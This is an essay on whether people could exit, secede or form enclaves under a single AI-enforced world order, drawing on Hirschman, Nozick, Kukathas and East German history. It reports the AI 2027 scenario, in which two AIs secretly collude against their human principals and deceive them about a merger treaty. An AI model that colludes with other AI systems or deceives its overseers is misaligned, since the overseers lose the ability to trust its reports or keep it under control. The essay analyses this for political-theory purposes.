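# Leaving a unified AI-governed order: exit, secession and protected enclaves

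## What could leaving mean in an order that covers the whole world?

Exit, secession and protected enclaves are ways for people to escape rules they do not want. A person who exits leaves an organisation or jurisdiction instead of trying to change it. A community that secedes takes its territory or resources with it and forms a separate jurisdiction. An enclave remains within the reach of the larger power, which exempts it from some or most of its rules. Political theorists have mostly discussed these options for a world of many states, where anyone who leaves one state arrives in another.

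Newer literature on advanced AI raises the possibility of a world with no other state to move to. States or AI developers might combine their AI systems into a unified order, meaning a single system of rule that is run or enforced by AI and that no rival can overpower. Such an order would control force, resources and the places people might go. Whether anyone could leave it depends heavily on what "leave" means, and people who argue about this often have different acts in mind.

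### How a merger could produce a single order

Two parties that each have a powerful AI, or the means to build one, may prefer separate systems if they cannot agree on what a shared one should do. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) points out that between states, this could mean an arms race in which both sides have less time to make their systems safe. The alternative is a merger, in which the parties agree to replace their separate AI systems, or those systems' goals, with one joint system.

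The *values handshakes* wiki entry on LessWrong, a forum about AI and rationality, illustrates the idea with a passage by the essayist Scott Alexander. Two superintelligences meet in space. One wants to turn the universe into paperclips and the other into thumbtacks. Both know that the paperclip-maker would have a 60% chance of winning a war. They could split the universe, or they could both rewrite themselves as a single successor that pursues paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix. Merging would let them use each resource for whichever product it suits better and face outside threats together.

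AI 2027, a detailed fictional scenario from April 2025, works through how two states might do this. After an arms build-up, the United States and China agree to replace both of their AIs with a successor, Consensus-1, which the two AIs design together. Neither country needs to trust the other for long. Suppose the replacement is 30% complete when one side cheats. The cheater must then fight the 30% of its own infrastructure that already runs the treaty-bound successor, and all of its adversary's infrastructure as well. Once most machines on both sides run the successor, they will also hunt down any data centre that either government has hidden. (In the story the deal is a sham. The two AIs have compromised with each other at the humans' expense, and Consensus-1 has no rival.)

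A story can show only that the steps are consistent with one another. If they are, the feature that makes the merger safe to enter also makes it hard to leave, because no party keeps a separate force to back its withdrawal.

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, treats the same device as a possible answer to commitment problems between nations. Rivals with different values would jointly design AI systems that embody a compromise, then give those systems the military means to enforce it. Forethought's later essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) adds that each side would have to verify that every military and law-enforcement AI on the other side really follows the treaty. That requires determining an AI's goals from its internal workings, which nobody can yet do reliably.

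A joint project could lead in the same direction, though less obviously. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* proposes a body with a monopoly, in law or in practice, on developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at any task. The newsletter version, *An international project to develop AGI*, names nine founding members: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The proposal aims to keep the leading country from becoming a dictatorship and to avoid locking in major decisions. It doesn't aim to create a unified order, but whoever controlled the monopoly would have much of what such an order needs.

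The standard term for such an order is "singleton", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defined as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Its powers include preventing any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and effectively controlling the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a sufficiently powerful superintelligent machine. Bostrom also counts a world in which all advanced cultures have come to share the same values, which would have no central government to secede from. A singleton may contain great variety, and a machine might only enforce a few background conditions, almost unnoticed in daily life.

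A unified order will usually be a singleton, but the two definitions differ on whether the order can survive a community's becoming independent. On Bostrom's account, a world government is not a singleton if there are independent space colonies within its reach. Taken literally, this means that a community that became fully independent nearby would end the singleton, however small it was. A unified order only has to be safe from being overpowered, so it could survive an independent neighbour with no army.

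### Four ways of leaving

Imagine a valley called Aldermoor, with 50,000 people, a hospital, a dam and a small data centre. Most residents want human judges and teachers, but the unified order provides AI for both. Before the merger, Aldermoor was a sovereign microstate, and its government signed the treaty as a minor founding party.

A nurse who grew up in Aldermoor finds it stifling and moves to a city on the coast. She leaves alone, or with her family, and takes her savings and her skills. The city's local rules now bind her instead of Aldermoor's, but the common rules, which bind every community in the order, still apply to her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of Association* observes that nobody today can leave state jurisdiction altogether either, and that a person who wants to leave one state needs another that will accept her. But that other state has a different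 government, whereas in a unified order the nurse's old and new communities are both under the same agency.

An exemption lets people stay where they are while freeing them from some of the order's rules. If Aldermoor gets permission to run its own courts and schools, its 50,000 residents keep what they had in the valley but must still follow the order's other rules, such as those on weapons or taxes. Existing states grant exemptions on a small scale. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after the eighth grade, while the Amish remained under American law in other respects. Because an exemption applies to the community as a whole, a family in Aldermoor that would have preferred the AI teachers gains nothing and may be worse off.

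If Aldermoor secedes, the community takes the valley, the dam and whatever else it can keep. The order's rules then no longer bind its residents, at least in law, except for any that Aldermoor accepts by treaty. Secession is the only one of the four acts that removes territory from the order's jurisdiction, and allocating territory is one of the powers by which Bostrom defines a singleton. Secession may not make Aldermoor much more secure, because a state of 50,000 people can be legally independent and still be unable to defend itself against a neighbour that controls every army on Earth.

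Withdrawal from the merger differs from secession, though the two are easy to confuse. The party that leaves is a signatory, such as Aldermoor's government or an AI company with no territory. It takes back what it put in, which might be its data centre, a copy of its old AI and its share of influence over the joint system's goals. If Aldermoor's government withdraws, it is no longer a party to the treaty, but its people may be no freer than before, because the valley is still within the order's reach. Aldermoor could even be worse off, because the common rules would still apply there and it would no longer have a say in them.

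Founders might also refuse each other a right to withdraw for a technical reason. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) studied an AI that serves several principals (the people, companies or states it acts for) who disagree about how the world works. They asked which policies are Pareto-optimal, meaning that no change would make one principal better off, by that principal's own estimate, without making another worse off. They found that to follow such a policy, the AI has to shift weight, as observations come in, towards the principals whose predictions were right.

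Their example is a cake. Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide it. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake is red, Bob 90% sure that it is green. If they start with equal weights and the cake is red, the robot multiplies each weight by the probability its owner gave to red:

0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for Alice, and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for Bob.

Alice now counts nine times as much as Bob. With the weights rescaled to 0.9 and 0.1, giving her the whole cake scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, against 20 for an even split, so she gets all of it. If the cake had been green, Bob would have gotten all of it. Beforehand, both prefer this arrangement, which is in effect a bet, because each expects 27 from it and only 20 from sharing.

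If the loser could withdraw after seeing the colour and take half the cake, whoever guessed wrong would always do so, and both would be back at 20. States that merged their AIs on these terms would face the same problem. The founder most eager to leave would be the one whose forecasts had failed and whose weight was therefore shrinking, as it had agreed. An unconditional right to withdraw would thus destroy the gains that made the merger attractive. The argument assumes that the founders know one another's beliefs at the start and still disagree. It also does not rule out a right to withdraw that requires the loser to give something up in return.

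All four acts are forms of exit, if the word can also cover a community that stays in place but leaves some of the rules. The economist Albert Hirschman made it standard to contrast exit with voice, which means trying to change an organisation or jurisdiction from within, by complaint, vote or protest. Aldermoor uses voice when it campaigns for human judges everywhere. Exit and voice can work together, since rulers may listen more to people who could leave. They can also compete for attention. The political theorist Susan Moller Okin, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites, asked why women in a restrictive culture should have to settle for the freedom to leave it when they could have a real say in how it runs. The same question could be asked about anyone who lives under a unified order and is attached to their home.

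### What kind of right a "right to leave" is

A right to leave in the order's constitution could mean at least four things, which the American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld (1879–1918) distinguished. The definitions here follow the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* (2005), but use "liberty" where it uses "privilege".

The nurse has a liberty to leave if she has no duty to stay. That liberty alone doesn't oblige anyone to let her through, so the order could still cancel the trains or leave her with nowhere to rent. In Hobbes's state of nature, likewise, everyone is at liberty to defend themselves, but no one has a right not to be attacked.

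A claim puts a duty on somebody else. If the nurse has a claim to leave, others have a duty not to obstruct her or, on a more generous version, a duty to help her, perhaps with transport or a place in the city. Philosophers call the first version negative and the second positive. Enforcing the negative version may take more work than people often suppose, because somebody has to police the obstructors. In a unified order, the body that polices them may also have the most reason to obstruct.

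A power is an ability to change one's own or someone else's rights and duties, as a spouse does by divorcing. If Aldermoor has a power to secede, a vote taken in the proper form itself ends the order's jurisdiction over the valley. Without that power, the vote only shows what the voters want. The nurse also needs a power to end her membership, or Aldermoor's courts may still treat her as a member after she moves and hold her liable for its taxes.

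Finally, someone has an immunity if others lack the ability to alter their rights. Under the US Constitution, Congress cannot require citizens to kneel daily before a cross, so citizens are immune from any such duty. If people had an immunity protecting their right to leave, the order could not repeal that right, even if those in charge changed their minds.

Most familiar rights combine these elements. Owning a computer includes a liberty to use it, a claim that others keep off it, a power to sell it, and an immunity against other people giving it away. A secure right to leave would combine them too. It also matters who holds each element. If Aldermoor had an immunity against the order but its residents had no claim against Aldermoor, the valley would be protected from interference while the nurse could still be trapped there.

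Immunity is the hardest part to provide. Hohfeld's scheme describes what an agency can do under the rules, but an agency that holds all the force may be able to ignore a right it has no legal power to repeal. Proposals for AI-enforced constitutions are partly attempts to prevent this.

### Why leaving bears on lock-in

Much of the interest in these questions comes from worry about the very long term. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define a feature of the long-term future as locked in at a certain time if its outcome is notably uncertain before then and much less uncertain afterwards, when far fewer possibilities have more than a trivial probability. Human extinction is one example of lock-in. They worry especially about global value lock-in, after which all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely ever to adopt others.

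If some people can leave the order and live by other values, and some of them probably will, then the order has not fixed everyone's values, even if it has fixed its own.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define lock-in by how likely a state is to change. They deliberately avoid defining it as a state that is almost impossible to change, because they would then have to say who counts as able to change it. By their definition, a right to leave does nothing to prevent lock-in if nobody will ever use it, and there are ways to ensure that nobody does. *Persistent Path-Dependence* describes a dictatorship after AGI that doesn't need to watch its citizens because it has designed them to approve of it. Such a regime could allow its citizens to leave.

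Global value lock-in also concerns only the values of powerful actors. If Aldermoor were exempt, with its human judges and no weapons, it would show that not everyone shares the order's values, but the values that steer the rest of the world could stay just as fixed. Leaving weakens this kind of lock-in only if those who leave have some power or might later acquire it, which is what a unified order has the most reason to prevent.

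A community that leaves can still close off its own future options. *Persistent Path-Dependence* notes that a single country could use AGI to lock in its own institutions without ruling anyone else. An independent Aldermoor with a capable enough data centre could set an AI to enforce its founding charter, including the requirement for human judges, even if the founders' great-grandchildren wanted to change it.

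## How does the option to leave restrain those in power?

The nurse who left Aldermoor for the coast may have helped her old neighbours as well as herself. If enough people follow her, the valley's council has a reason to find out why, and a council that knows people could leave has a reason to treat them better before anyone does. Much of the case for a right to leave rests on this effect on those who govern. The standard account of it is Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970).

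### Exit, voice and loyalty

Hirschman begins with an organisation whose performance is slipping, such as a firm, trade union, school or state. Some members respond by leaving. The managers see sales or membership fall and, if the loss hurts, look for the cause and try to fix it. Exit is easy because someone who switches brands doesn't have to persuade anybody or explain why. But without an explanation, the managers learn only that something is wrong and have to find the cause themselves.

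Voice gives those in power more information than exit does, but it takes more work. Somebody has to find out who is responsible, gather other unhappy members and keep up the pressure, and members who don't help benefit just as much from any improvement. Hirschman thought other economists undervalued voice. He quoted Milton Friedman, who wanted parents to show what they thought of a school by moving their children to another one, instead of going through "cumbrous political channels". Hirschman replied that parents could simply tell the school, and suggested that training in economics made this option easier to overlook.

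Exit doesn't always work as a signal. If everyone leaves at the first lapse, the organisation collapses before it can respond, so Hirschman thought it best to have a mixture of alert members, whose departure warns managers of the problem, and inert ones, whose money pays for fixing it. Managers also learn little from exit if their rivals are equally bad. When three carmakers all build unsafe cars, each loses angry customers to the other two but gains some of theirs, so sales may not fall at any of them.

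In Hirschman's scheme, loyalty keeps a member from leaving as soon as somewhere else looks better. This leaves time for voice to work, and a loyal member who could still leave can threaten to do so. The political theorist Brian Barry thought the concept too convenient, calling it an "ad hoc equation-filler" that could account for almost any outcome.

The book also warns that the option to leave can weaken pressure on those in power, because the first people to go are often those who care most about quality and would have complained the loudest. Hirschman's example was Nigeria's state railway, which remained bad even though lorries were taking its freight. Its most demanding customers had left, and public money covered the losses. State schools can decline in the same way when the parents most likely to complain move their children to private ones. Some rulers use this effect deliberately.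 Latin American governments, for example, had long encouraged their opponents to go into exile, an arrangement Hirschman called a "conspiracy in restraint of voice".

### How heavy a burden can a ruler impose?

Some simple arithmetic shows how strong the restraint is. Suppose that life in Aldermoor is worth u to a resident before any burdens, and that the council imposes a burden x on her, in taxes, irksome rules or bad treatment. Her outside option, meaning what she would have after leaving, is worth o, and the move itself costs her c. She stays as long as

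u − x ≥ o − c.

The heaviest burden the council can impose without losing her is therefore u − o + c. If u = 100, o = 80 and c = 5, that is

100 − 80 + 5 = 25.

Under a burden of 25, she keeps 75 by staying and would have 75 after moving. At 26 she goes.

If the coast improves by 10, the council's limit falls to 15. If life in the valley improves by 10, the limit rises to 35, but it also rises to 35 if the council makes leaving harder by 10. A ruler who wants to take more thus has a choice between building a better hospital and building a fence. Loyalty acts like an extra cost of leaving, so a resident whose attachment to the valley is worth 10 will also bear up to 35. And if the coast is good enough, the limit is negative. At o = 110 the council would have to pay her 5 to stay. (An agency that set both o and c could choose its own limit.)

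The formula gives only the maximum burden the council can impose, and residents with a say in its decisions may get better terms. The political scientist Scott Gehlbach, who turned Hirschman's account into a game-theoretic model in 2006, treats voice as members' capacity to take part in setting policy. Members must spend resources to organise, but voice gives them a share of the surplus from avoiding exit. In the first example that surplus is 25, and a council that decides alone can take all of it. If each resident spends 3 on organising and they win back half of the surplus, the burden falls from 25 to 12.5 and each is 9.5 better off.

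The political scientists William Roberts Clark, Matt Golder and Sona Golder concluded from a model they published in 2017 that voice could not work without a threat to leave. Their example is Sweden's Wallenberg family, which controlled 40% of the country's stock market. Even Social Democratic governments kept taxes on invested capital low, because the family could have taken its money abroad. Workers could make no such threat, and their wages were easier to tax.

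The conclusion is probably too strong. The model treats politics as a fight over a pie of fixed size and leaves out how people come to organise. People who can't leave may organise because they have no other remedy. The political scientist Luis Medina imagines a dictator wondering whether he can safely raise water charges fivefold. Nobody can do without water or buy it more cheaply elsewhere, so everyone has the same reason to protest at the same time. But fear of an uprising restrains this dictator, and a unified order that held all the force might not have that fear.

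### Moving as a political freedom

The economist Charles Tiebout, in *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* (1956), worked out what would happen if moving were free. Economists had doubted that a government could discover how much its citizens wanted public goods such as parks and policing, because anyone who expects others to pay has a reason to hide what they want. Tiebout argued that people reveal their preferences by choosing where to live. A family willing to pay high taxes for good schools picks one suburb, while a couple who want a golf course and low taxes pick another.

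His assumptions are severe. People know what every community offers, have many to choose from, and move to whichever suits them best. Nobody has to live near a job, because everyone lives on dividends. No community's services help or harm its neighbours. Each community tries to attract residents when it is below the size at which it provides its services most cheaply, and to put them off when it is above that size. Under these assumptions, people sort themselves into communities that provide roughly what they want, without needing to vote. In the formula, c is zero and somewhere just as good is always available, so no council can impose any burden beyond the price of what it provides.

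Tiebout used people's choice of where to live to explain local spending. The legal scholar Ilya Somin, in *Free to Move* (2020), makes that kind of choice central to political freedom. A single ballot among millions almost never decides an election, so voters have little reason to study the issues. People who "vote with their feet" decide which government they live under, so they have good reason to learn about it first. Somin wants more such choices between countries, within federations and among private planned communities.

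In *Voting with Your Feet* (2011), the democratic theorist Mark Warren argues that democracies should design powers of exit into their institutions as carefully as they distribute votes and voice. He treats exit as part of democratic theory, not just as a market alternative to democracy.

In *Exit Left* (2017), the political theorist Robert S. Taylor starts from the republican idea that people are unfree if they are dominated, meaning subject to a power that could interfere with them at will, even if it never does. Republicans have usually relied on laws, courts and public contestation to prevent domination. Taylor adds competition, mobility and public support for people who couldn't otherwise afford to leave a bad employer, marriage or town. The formula fits this view rather well because u − o + c measures what a ruler could impose, whether or not the ruler does so, and a kind council with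 a limit of 70 therefore dominates its residents more than a greedy one with a limit of 5.

The programmer and blogger Curtis Yarvin proposed relying on exit alone. Smith and Burrows (2021), in *Software, Sovereignty and the Post-Neoliberal Politics of Exit*, describe his "Patchwork", a world of tens or even hundreds of thousands of sovereign mini-countries. A joint-stock company would govern each one without regard to the residents' opinions, and anyone who disliked it could move. Yarvin summarizes this as "all 'exit,' no 'voice'". Residents would have no claim to the surplus. Their only protection would be the limit on how much a company could take before they left, and every company would have a motive to raise that limit.

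Freedom to move also conflicts with the freedom to keep people out. In *The right to move and the right to exclude*, Graham (2021) objects that Somin leaves too little room for exclusion, which some communities need to exist. Speakers of a minority language might agree to sell their houses only to other speakers. A village might block building to preserve its fields. In each case, an individual owner can profit by selling to an outsider or building, but if enough owners do so, the group loses what it meant to protect. Aldermoor faces the same problem, since its human courts might not survive an influx of people who came for the scenery and would rather have AI judges. But every community that excludes newcomers also worsens the options for people elsewhere who want to leave. Graham would let some places experiment with open borders while others kept the power to exclude, provided that people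 had real alternatives.

### What happens to those who stay

Graham also raises an objection similar to Hirschman's warning. People who escape a bad regime gain freedom, but those who remain may end up with even less, because a steady loss of people and capital may make regime change less likely.

The formula can show when this happens. Suppose Aldermoor has two kinds of resident. A young engineer would do well elsewhere and could move easily (o = 90, c = 5), so she will bear a burden of at most 15. An elderly farmer would do less well elsewhere and would find moving hard (o = 60, c = 30), so he will bear up to 70. The council wants to take as much as it can but has to treat everyone alike. With 90 engineers and 10 farmers, a burden of 15 keeps everyone and yields 1,500, while a burden of 70 keeps only the farmers and yields 700. The council therefore chooses 15, and the engineers' mobility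 protects the farmers too. With 50 of each, a burden of 15 still yields 1,500 but a burden of 70 yields 3,500, so the council chooses 70, the engineers leave, and the farmers stay and bear the higher burden.

With these numbers, the farmers are protected only while engineers make up more than about 79% of the valley. Each engineer who leaves for an unrelated reason, such as marriage, brings the farmers closer to losing that protection. If the council can charge the two groups different amounts, as Sweden could with capital and wages, the farmers have no protection, whatever the engineers' share.

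There is some historical evidence for the worry. More than a million Germans emigrated to the United States in the five years after the failed revolutions of 1848, many of them for political reasons. *Exit and Voice*, a study of Germany from 1848 to 1933, found that where the emigration rate between 1848 and 1854 was one standard deviation higher, the Nazi Party's later share of the vote was 0.1 to 0.3 standard deviations higher. Earlier and later waves, which had economic causes, did not have this effect. The votes came some eighty years and a world war after the departures, and the places that lost most people may have differed in other respects. Still, the contrast between the waves is what one would expect if the effect came from losing dissenters.

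Somin denies that people have a duty to stay and repair their country, and Graham agrees. But Graham objects that total freedom could fall when people leave, even if none of them did anything wrong.

A better reply, I think some readers will feel, is that locking the gates may not help the farmers either.

If the council raises the engineers' cost of leaving from 5 to 60, their limit rises to 100 − 90 + 60 = 70, and the council can charge everyone 70. Keeping the engineers from leaving helps the farmers only if the engineers protest and the protest succeeds.

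### East Germany, 1949–1989

East Germany allows a comparison between a period when people could cross the border and a later one when they could not. Soviet troops crushed strikes and demonstrations in June 1953, and for the rest of the decade ordinary people protested mainly by leaving. More than two and a half million had gone west by the early 1960s, according to *Nonviolent Struggle and the Revolution in East Germany* (Bleiker, 1993). This period fits Hirschman's original theory well, which held that discontent released through exit is no longer available to drive voice.

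On 13 August 1961 the East German government began to build the Berlin Wall. Until 1989, opposition came mostly from reform-minded communists within the elite, and the state imprisoned or expelled many of them. Protest should have grown if the Wall had only kept discontented people in the country. Tietzel and Weber (1994), in *The Economics of the Iron Curtain and the Berlin Wall*, argue that the regime could not have suppressed opposition effectively without prohibiting exit. The formula suggests why, since punishment is also a burden. Threatening to ruin someone's career achieves little if she can take a train to West Berlin. By raising c, the Wall let the government punish more heavily.

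*A Little Lift in the Iron Curtain* (2025) reports that 79% of autocracies restrict their citizens' foreign movement to some degree, compared with 4% of democracies. The paper is about a reform in late 1983, when East Germany gave in to international pressure and let an additional 65,200 people leave. The regime still chose who could go. Officials normally rejected a first application to see whether the applicant would persist, and applicants risked losing their jobs or university places. Many tried to show that they were too much trouble to keep, by refusing to vote, tying white ribbons to their car aerials or repeatedly breaking the law.

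The study compares counties that lost more people with counties that lost fewer, before and after the reform. At first, as the government had hoped, crime of every kind fell in the high-emigration counties, and ordinary crime stayed lower. But several years later, petitions to emigrate rose sharply there, as did border-related political crimes such as attempts to cross illegally. Those who had left could now help friends and relatives to follow, and their neighbours had seen the government grant visas to people who defied it. An internal government report estimated that each permitted exit produced one or two new applicants.

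In 1989 the government lost control of the border. Hungary, a fellow member of the Soviet bloc, began dismantling its fence with Austria in May and opened the crossing to East Germans on 11 September. About 15,000 reached the West within three days. Protest at home grew, although the steam theory implies that it should have weakened. Bleiker puts turnout at Leipzig's Monday demonstrations at 25,000 on 2 October, 70,000 on 9 October and 120,000 on 16 October. More than half a million people marched in East Berlin on 4 November, while about 10,000 a day were leaving the country. The Wall opened on 9 November.

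Hirschman (1993), in *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic*, revised his view in response. For most of East Germany's history, exit (leaving) and voice (protest) had worked mainly as alternatives, but in 1989 they combined to bring the regime down. The departures prompted protest from people who had no wish to leave. Some demonstrators chanted "We want out", and others answered "We're staying here", which activists later told Hirschman could mean "you won't get rid of us".

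Emigration from East Germany may have spurred protest in 1989 partly because everyone could see it. Emigrants in 1984 had left quietly, as a Protestant bishop complained at the time, while those who left in 1989 filled embassies and special trains in front of the world's cameras. Pfaff (2006), in *Exit-Voice Dynamics and the Collapse of East Germany*, argues that the mass exit gave protesters a focal point, so that people who had kept their discontent private could act on it together.

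Soviet restraint also contributed to this outcome. The Soviet Union had sent troops to crush the East German uprising in 1953, but under Mikhail Gorbachev it would no longer do so. If it had, the Leipzig protests might have been crushed too, no matter how many East Germans had left for Austria.

### What the restraint depends on

East Germans had an unusually good destination. West Germany was richer, shared their language, treated them as citizens when they arrived, and had a government that East Berlin did not control. For people whom no other state will admit, o may be so low that they would put up with almost anything.

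West Germany was open to East Germans throughout the Berlin Wall's 28 years, but few could risk trying to reach it. Leaving became less dangerous in September 1989, when Hungary let East Germans cross its border into Austria. People who leave a place may also lose a job, a home and, if they belong to a close community, most of the people they know. These losses often matter more than the fare.

For the option to leave to restrain a ruler, the ruler must also lose something when people go. The East German leadership was glad to be rid of the dissident singer Wolf Biermann, whom it expelled in 1976, and his departure did nothing to restrain it. But in the exodus of 1989, the state lost people it needed, many of them young. Bleiker cites an estimate that the loss came to about a million marks of working potential per emigrant. Hospitals, factories and public transport broke down or barely ran,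 and the government sent in soldiers who could not replace the missing workers. A government with machines that could do those jobs might have let all the emigrants go.

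## What would many self-governing communities under one enforcer look like?

In a unified order, unlike in divided Germany, every destination would be under the same enforcer, so people could choose between different ways of life only if that enforcer let communities differ. Writers designed such worlds long before anyone asked whether AI might run one. The best-known designs come from the philosopher Robert Nozick, the political theorist Chandran Kukathas and the essayist Scott Alexander. All three want people to sort themselves into communities with very different rules, but they disagree about how much a power above those communities should do. Kukathas would rather have no supreme power.

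### Nozick's framework for utopia

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick defended a minimal state, which protects people against force, theft and fraud, enforces contracts, and does little else. Such a state can seem drab, so in the last part of the book he tried to show that it could also be inspiring.

Nozick starts with a thought experiment. Suppose a man can create any world he likes, with any inhabitants, just by imagining it. The inhabitants have the same power, so anyone who dislikes a world can imagine another and go there, and the people she meets there can leave too. Most worlds would empty quickly. If the man imagines a palace full of servants, for example, the servants would leave to imagine palaces of their own. A world is stable if nobody in it can think of another that they would prefer and that they believe would last. Ralf Bader, in *The framework for utopia*, takes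 this as Nozick's definition of utopia, since a stable world is the best possible one in the eyes of everyone who lives there. Because people want different things, there will be many such worlds.

In a stable world, each person receives her marginal contribution, the amount by which her joining raises what the others have, as workers do in a competitive labour market. Suppose a world of fishermen would gain 40 from having the Aldermoor nurse among them. If they offer her 25, she can imagine a second world that would gain just as much and would offer her 30, and then a third that would offer 35. The bidding stops at 40, when her presence leaves the others no surplus. The worlds cannot agree to keep her pay down, because she can always imagine another bidder. As in Tiebout's model, moving is free and somewhere equally good always exists, so no world can impose a burden on its members.

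Nozick allowed that people who all accept another rule, such as equal shares, can live by it, and that a dissenter will leave to join people who agree with her. People also benefit from good company, and their companions may lose nothing by it. A talented person therefore has little reason to seek out a world of less talented people who would value her above everyone else. In Nozick's words, "No one will choose to be a queen bee." He also had no proof that stable worlds exist. Suppose a community of n people produces n² and shares it equally, so that each member gets n. Members of a community of 100 then get ten times as much as members of a community of 10, and everyone keeps leaving for somewhere bigger.

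Someone imagining a world in Nozick's thought experiment could fill it with servants who want only to serve him and would never leave, however badly he treated them. Nozick therefore forbids imagining people whose wants, as far as the imaginer knows, guarantee that they will stay. He added this rule to fix a thought experiment, but a unified order that could shape what its citizens want could keep real people from wanting to leave.

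Nozick lists four ways in which the real world departs from the model. People can't create neighbours at will, so a would-be founder may find too few people who share her tastes. Communities interfere with each other, which leads to disputes and a need for defence. Finding out about other communities and moving to one takes time and money. Some communities will keep their members ignorant of the alternatives or try to stop them leaving.

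The society that remains has a wide range of communities, which people can enter if the members accept them, leave if they wish, and try to reshape. Nozick calls this arrangement the framework and identifies it with the minimal state. Its central authority mainly stops communities from invading one another or seizing one another's people and property. The communities themselves don't have to be libertarian. As the Fraser Institute's *A Framework for Utopia* (2023) explains, one might hold all property in common like a kibbutz while its neighbour builds public life around a particular form of worship, and Nozick thought it possible that none would choose capitalism.

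He gives two reasons for wanting this variety. The simpler one is that people differ. He lists about forty people, including Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Moses, Yogi Berra and Emma Goldman, and asks whether one kind of life could be best for all of them.

Nozick's other reason is for readers who still believe in a single ideal society. He argues that people and their relationships are too complicated for any planner to work out the ideal in advance. It is better to let people try many communities and abandon the ones that disappoint them. This filters out bad communities, and the filter improves because people who have seen a few communities fail judge the next ones better. So even someone certain that one society is best for everybody should want the framework, as a way to find out which one it is. Bader points out that Nozick offers this argument only as a fallback, since he thought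 the assumption of a single ideal was false.

### Does the framework really suit everyone?

Bader finds three arguments for Nozick's minimal state in these pages and doubts that any of them fully supports his conclusion. If the minimal state is inspiring because it makes the thought experiment real, it will inspire people who value choice or variety, but someone who thinks the whole world should live by one faith has no reason to feel inspired. A state more extensive than the minimal one could also leave room for many communities.

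Bader sees more promise in the idea that the minimal state is common ground. Any state that does more must forbid some kind of community, and somebody might have liked that kind best. Because a minimal state forbids none, everyone could in principle live in their favourite community under it, whatever they turn out to want. Bader accepts this only for wishes about one's own community. People also have wishes about how others live and about the framework itself, and these conflict, so no arrangement can satisfy them all. Nobody in Nozick's world gets to choose the framework, so a person who would have preferred a different one has to live under this one whichever community she joins.

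The people Nozick calls imperialists, who would use force to make others live as they do, have the most reason to complain. He contrasts them with missionaries, who rely on persuasion, and existentialists, who are content to let others differ. The blog post *What is Utopia?* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2016) concludes that Nozick's framework has no room for an imperialist community and is therefore less neutral than it looks. Bader answers critics of this kind by arguing that the framework forbids only imperialist behaviour. Imperialists may found a community, govern it by their own principles and still wish everyone else belonged to it. That seems right, though they would still have a grievance that moving to another community could not resolve.

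The common-ground argument also permits things that Nozick would have hated. Its only test is whether everyone now alive is in the community they like best, so a ruler could pass by killing the discontented or brainwashing them until they were content. Nozick's theory of individual rights forbids both, but he meant the argument about utopia to stand without that theory. Philosophical Disquisitions considers also requiring that people's preferences be authentic, and gives the example of a dancer whose mother drilled the ambition to dance into her from childhood. But philosophers don't agree on how to tell an authentic preference from a manipulated one, and an enforcer would have to decide.

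Nozick's theory of rights and the utopia argument also conflict over promises to stay. Suppose the nurse signed a contract to live in Aldermoor for ten years and wants to leave after three. On the theory of rights, the council may hold her to it. On the utopia argument, her signature is irrelevant, because Aldermoor is no longer a utopia if it keeps someone who would rather live elsewhere.

Bader thinks the facts determine whether the minimal state is the best means of getting people into communities they like. If the fare to the coast keeps people in places they dislike, a state that taxed everybody to pay the fare might do better. A state that aimed for the best overall match might also force some people to stay. If Aldermoor's hospital could not run without the nurse, and nobody else would live in the valley without a hospital, holding her there would leave one person in a community she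 dislikes and 49,999 in one they like. A right to leave that rests only on how well people are matched with communities might not protect someone in her position.

### Kukathas's archipelago

Kukathas (2003), in *The liberal archipelago*, starts from conscience, arguing that people disagree about how to live and that each should be free to follow their own convictions. This usually means joining others who share them, so Kukathas treats freedom of association as the fundamental principle of a free society. Kavalski (2005), in *Emilian Kavalski on The Liberal Archipelago*, quotes a description of liberalism as a theory of "how the many can coexist", and Kukathas denies that liberalism should try to unify them.

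Norton (2021), in *Illiberal groups in a liberal society*, explains that in the metaphor the liberal society is the sea and associations are the islands. The society is liberal because people can form islands and move between them, however illiberal the islands themselves are. Most liberals think freedom of association and exit are necessary for a liberal society, but Norton notes that Kukathas is unusual in thinking they are also sufficient.

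The state in this scheme neither makes minorities conform nor helps them survive. In *Theoretical Foundations of Multiculturalism*, Kukathas compares his view with those of two other liberals. Will Kymlicka would give minority cultures special rights and support if they respect their members' basic civil rights. Brian Barry would have the state protect women within the family and oversee education so that communities cannot teach children implausible beliefs. Kukathas thinks both approaches would let whoever dominates the state impose their values on everyone else. Under Kukathas's scheme, Aldermoor could keep its human judges, but it would get no subsidy if its young people moved to the coast and the courts ran short of staff.

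Kukathas admits that no real government could be so neutral. Taken to its logical conclusion, his theory describes a world with no political regime, which he calls "anarcho-multiculturalism". Even in a less extreme form, he sees a free society as competing and overlapping jurisdictions without a hierarchy of authorities.

In *Two Constructions of Libertarianism*, Kukathas (2009) imagines two societies that both accept the rule that nobody may start the use of force. In one, the Federation of Liberty, outsiders apply the rule only to their own dealings with a community. A community that leaves others alone can run its affairs as it likes, even if it holds members against their will. Outsiders may broadcast news of a better life to those members, but the community may block the signal. If a member escapes, whoever takes her in does not have to send her back. A captive may also appoint agents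 to rescue her, but she cannot do so if she is unable to get a message out, and would-be rescuers have no right to come in and ask whether she wants their help.

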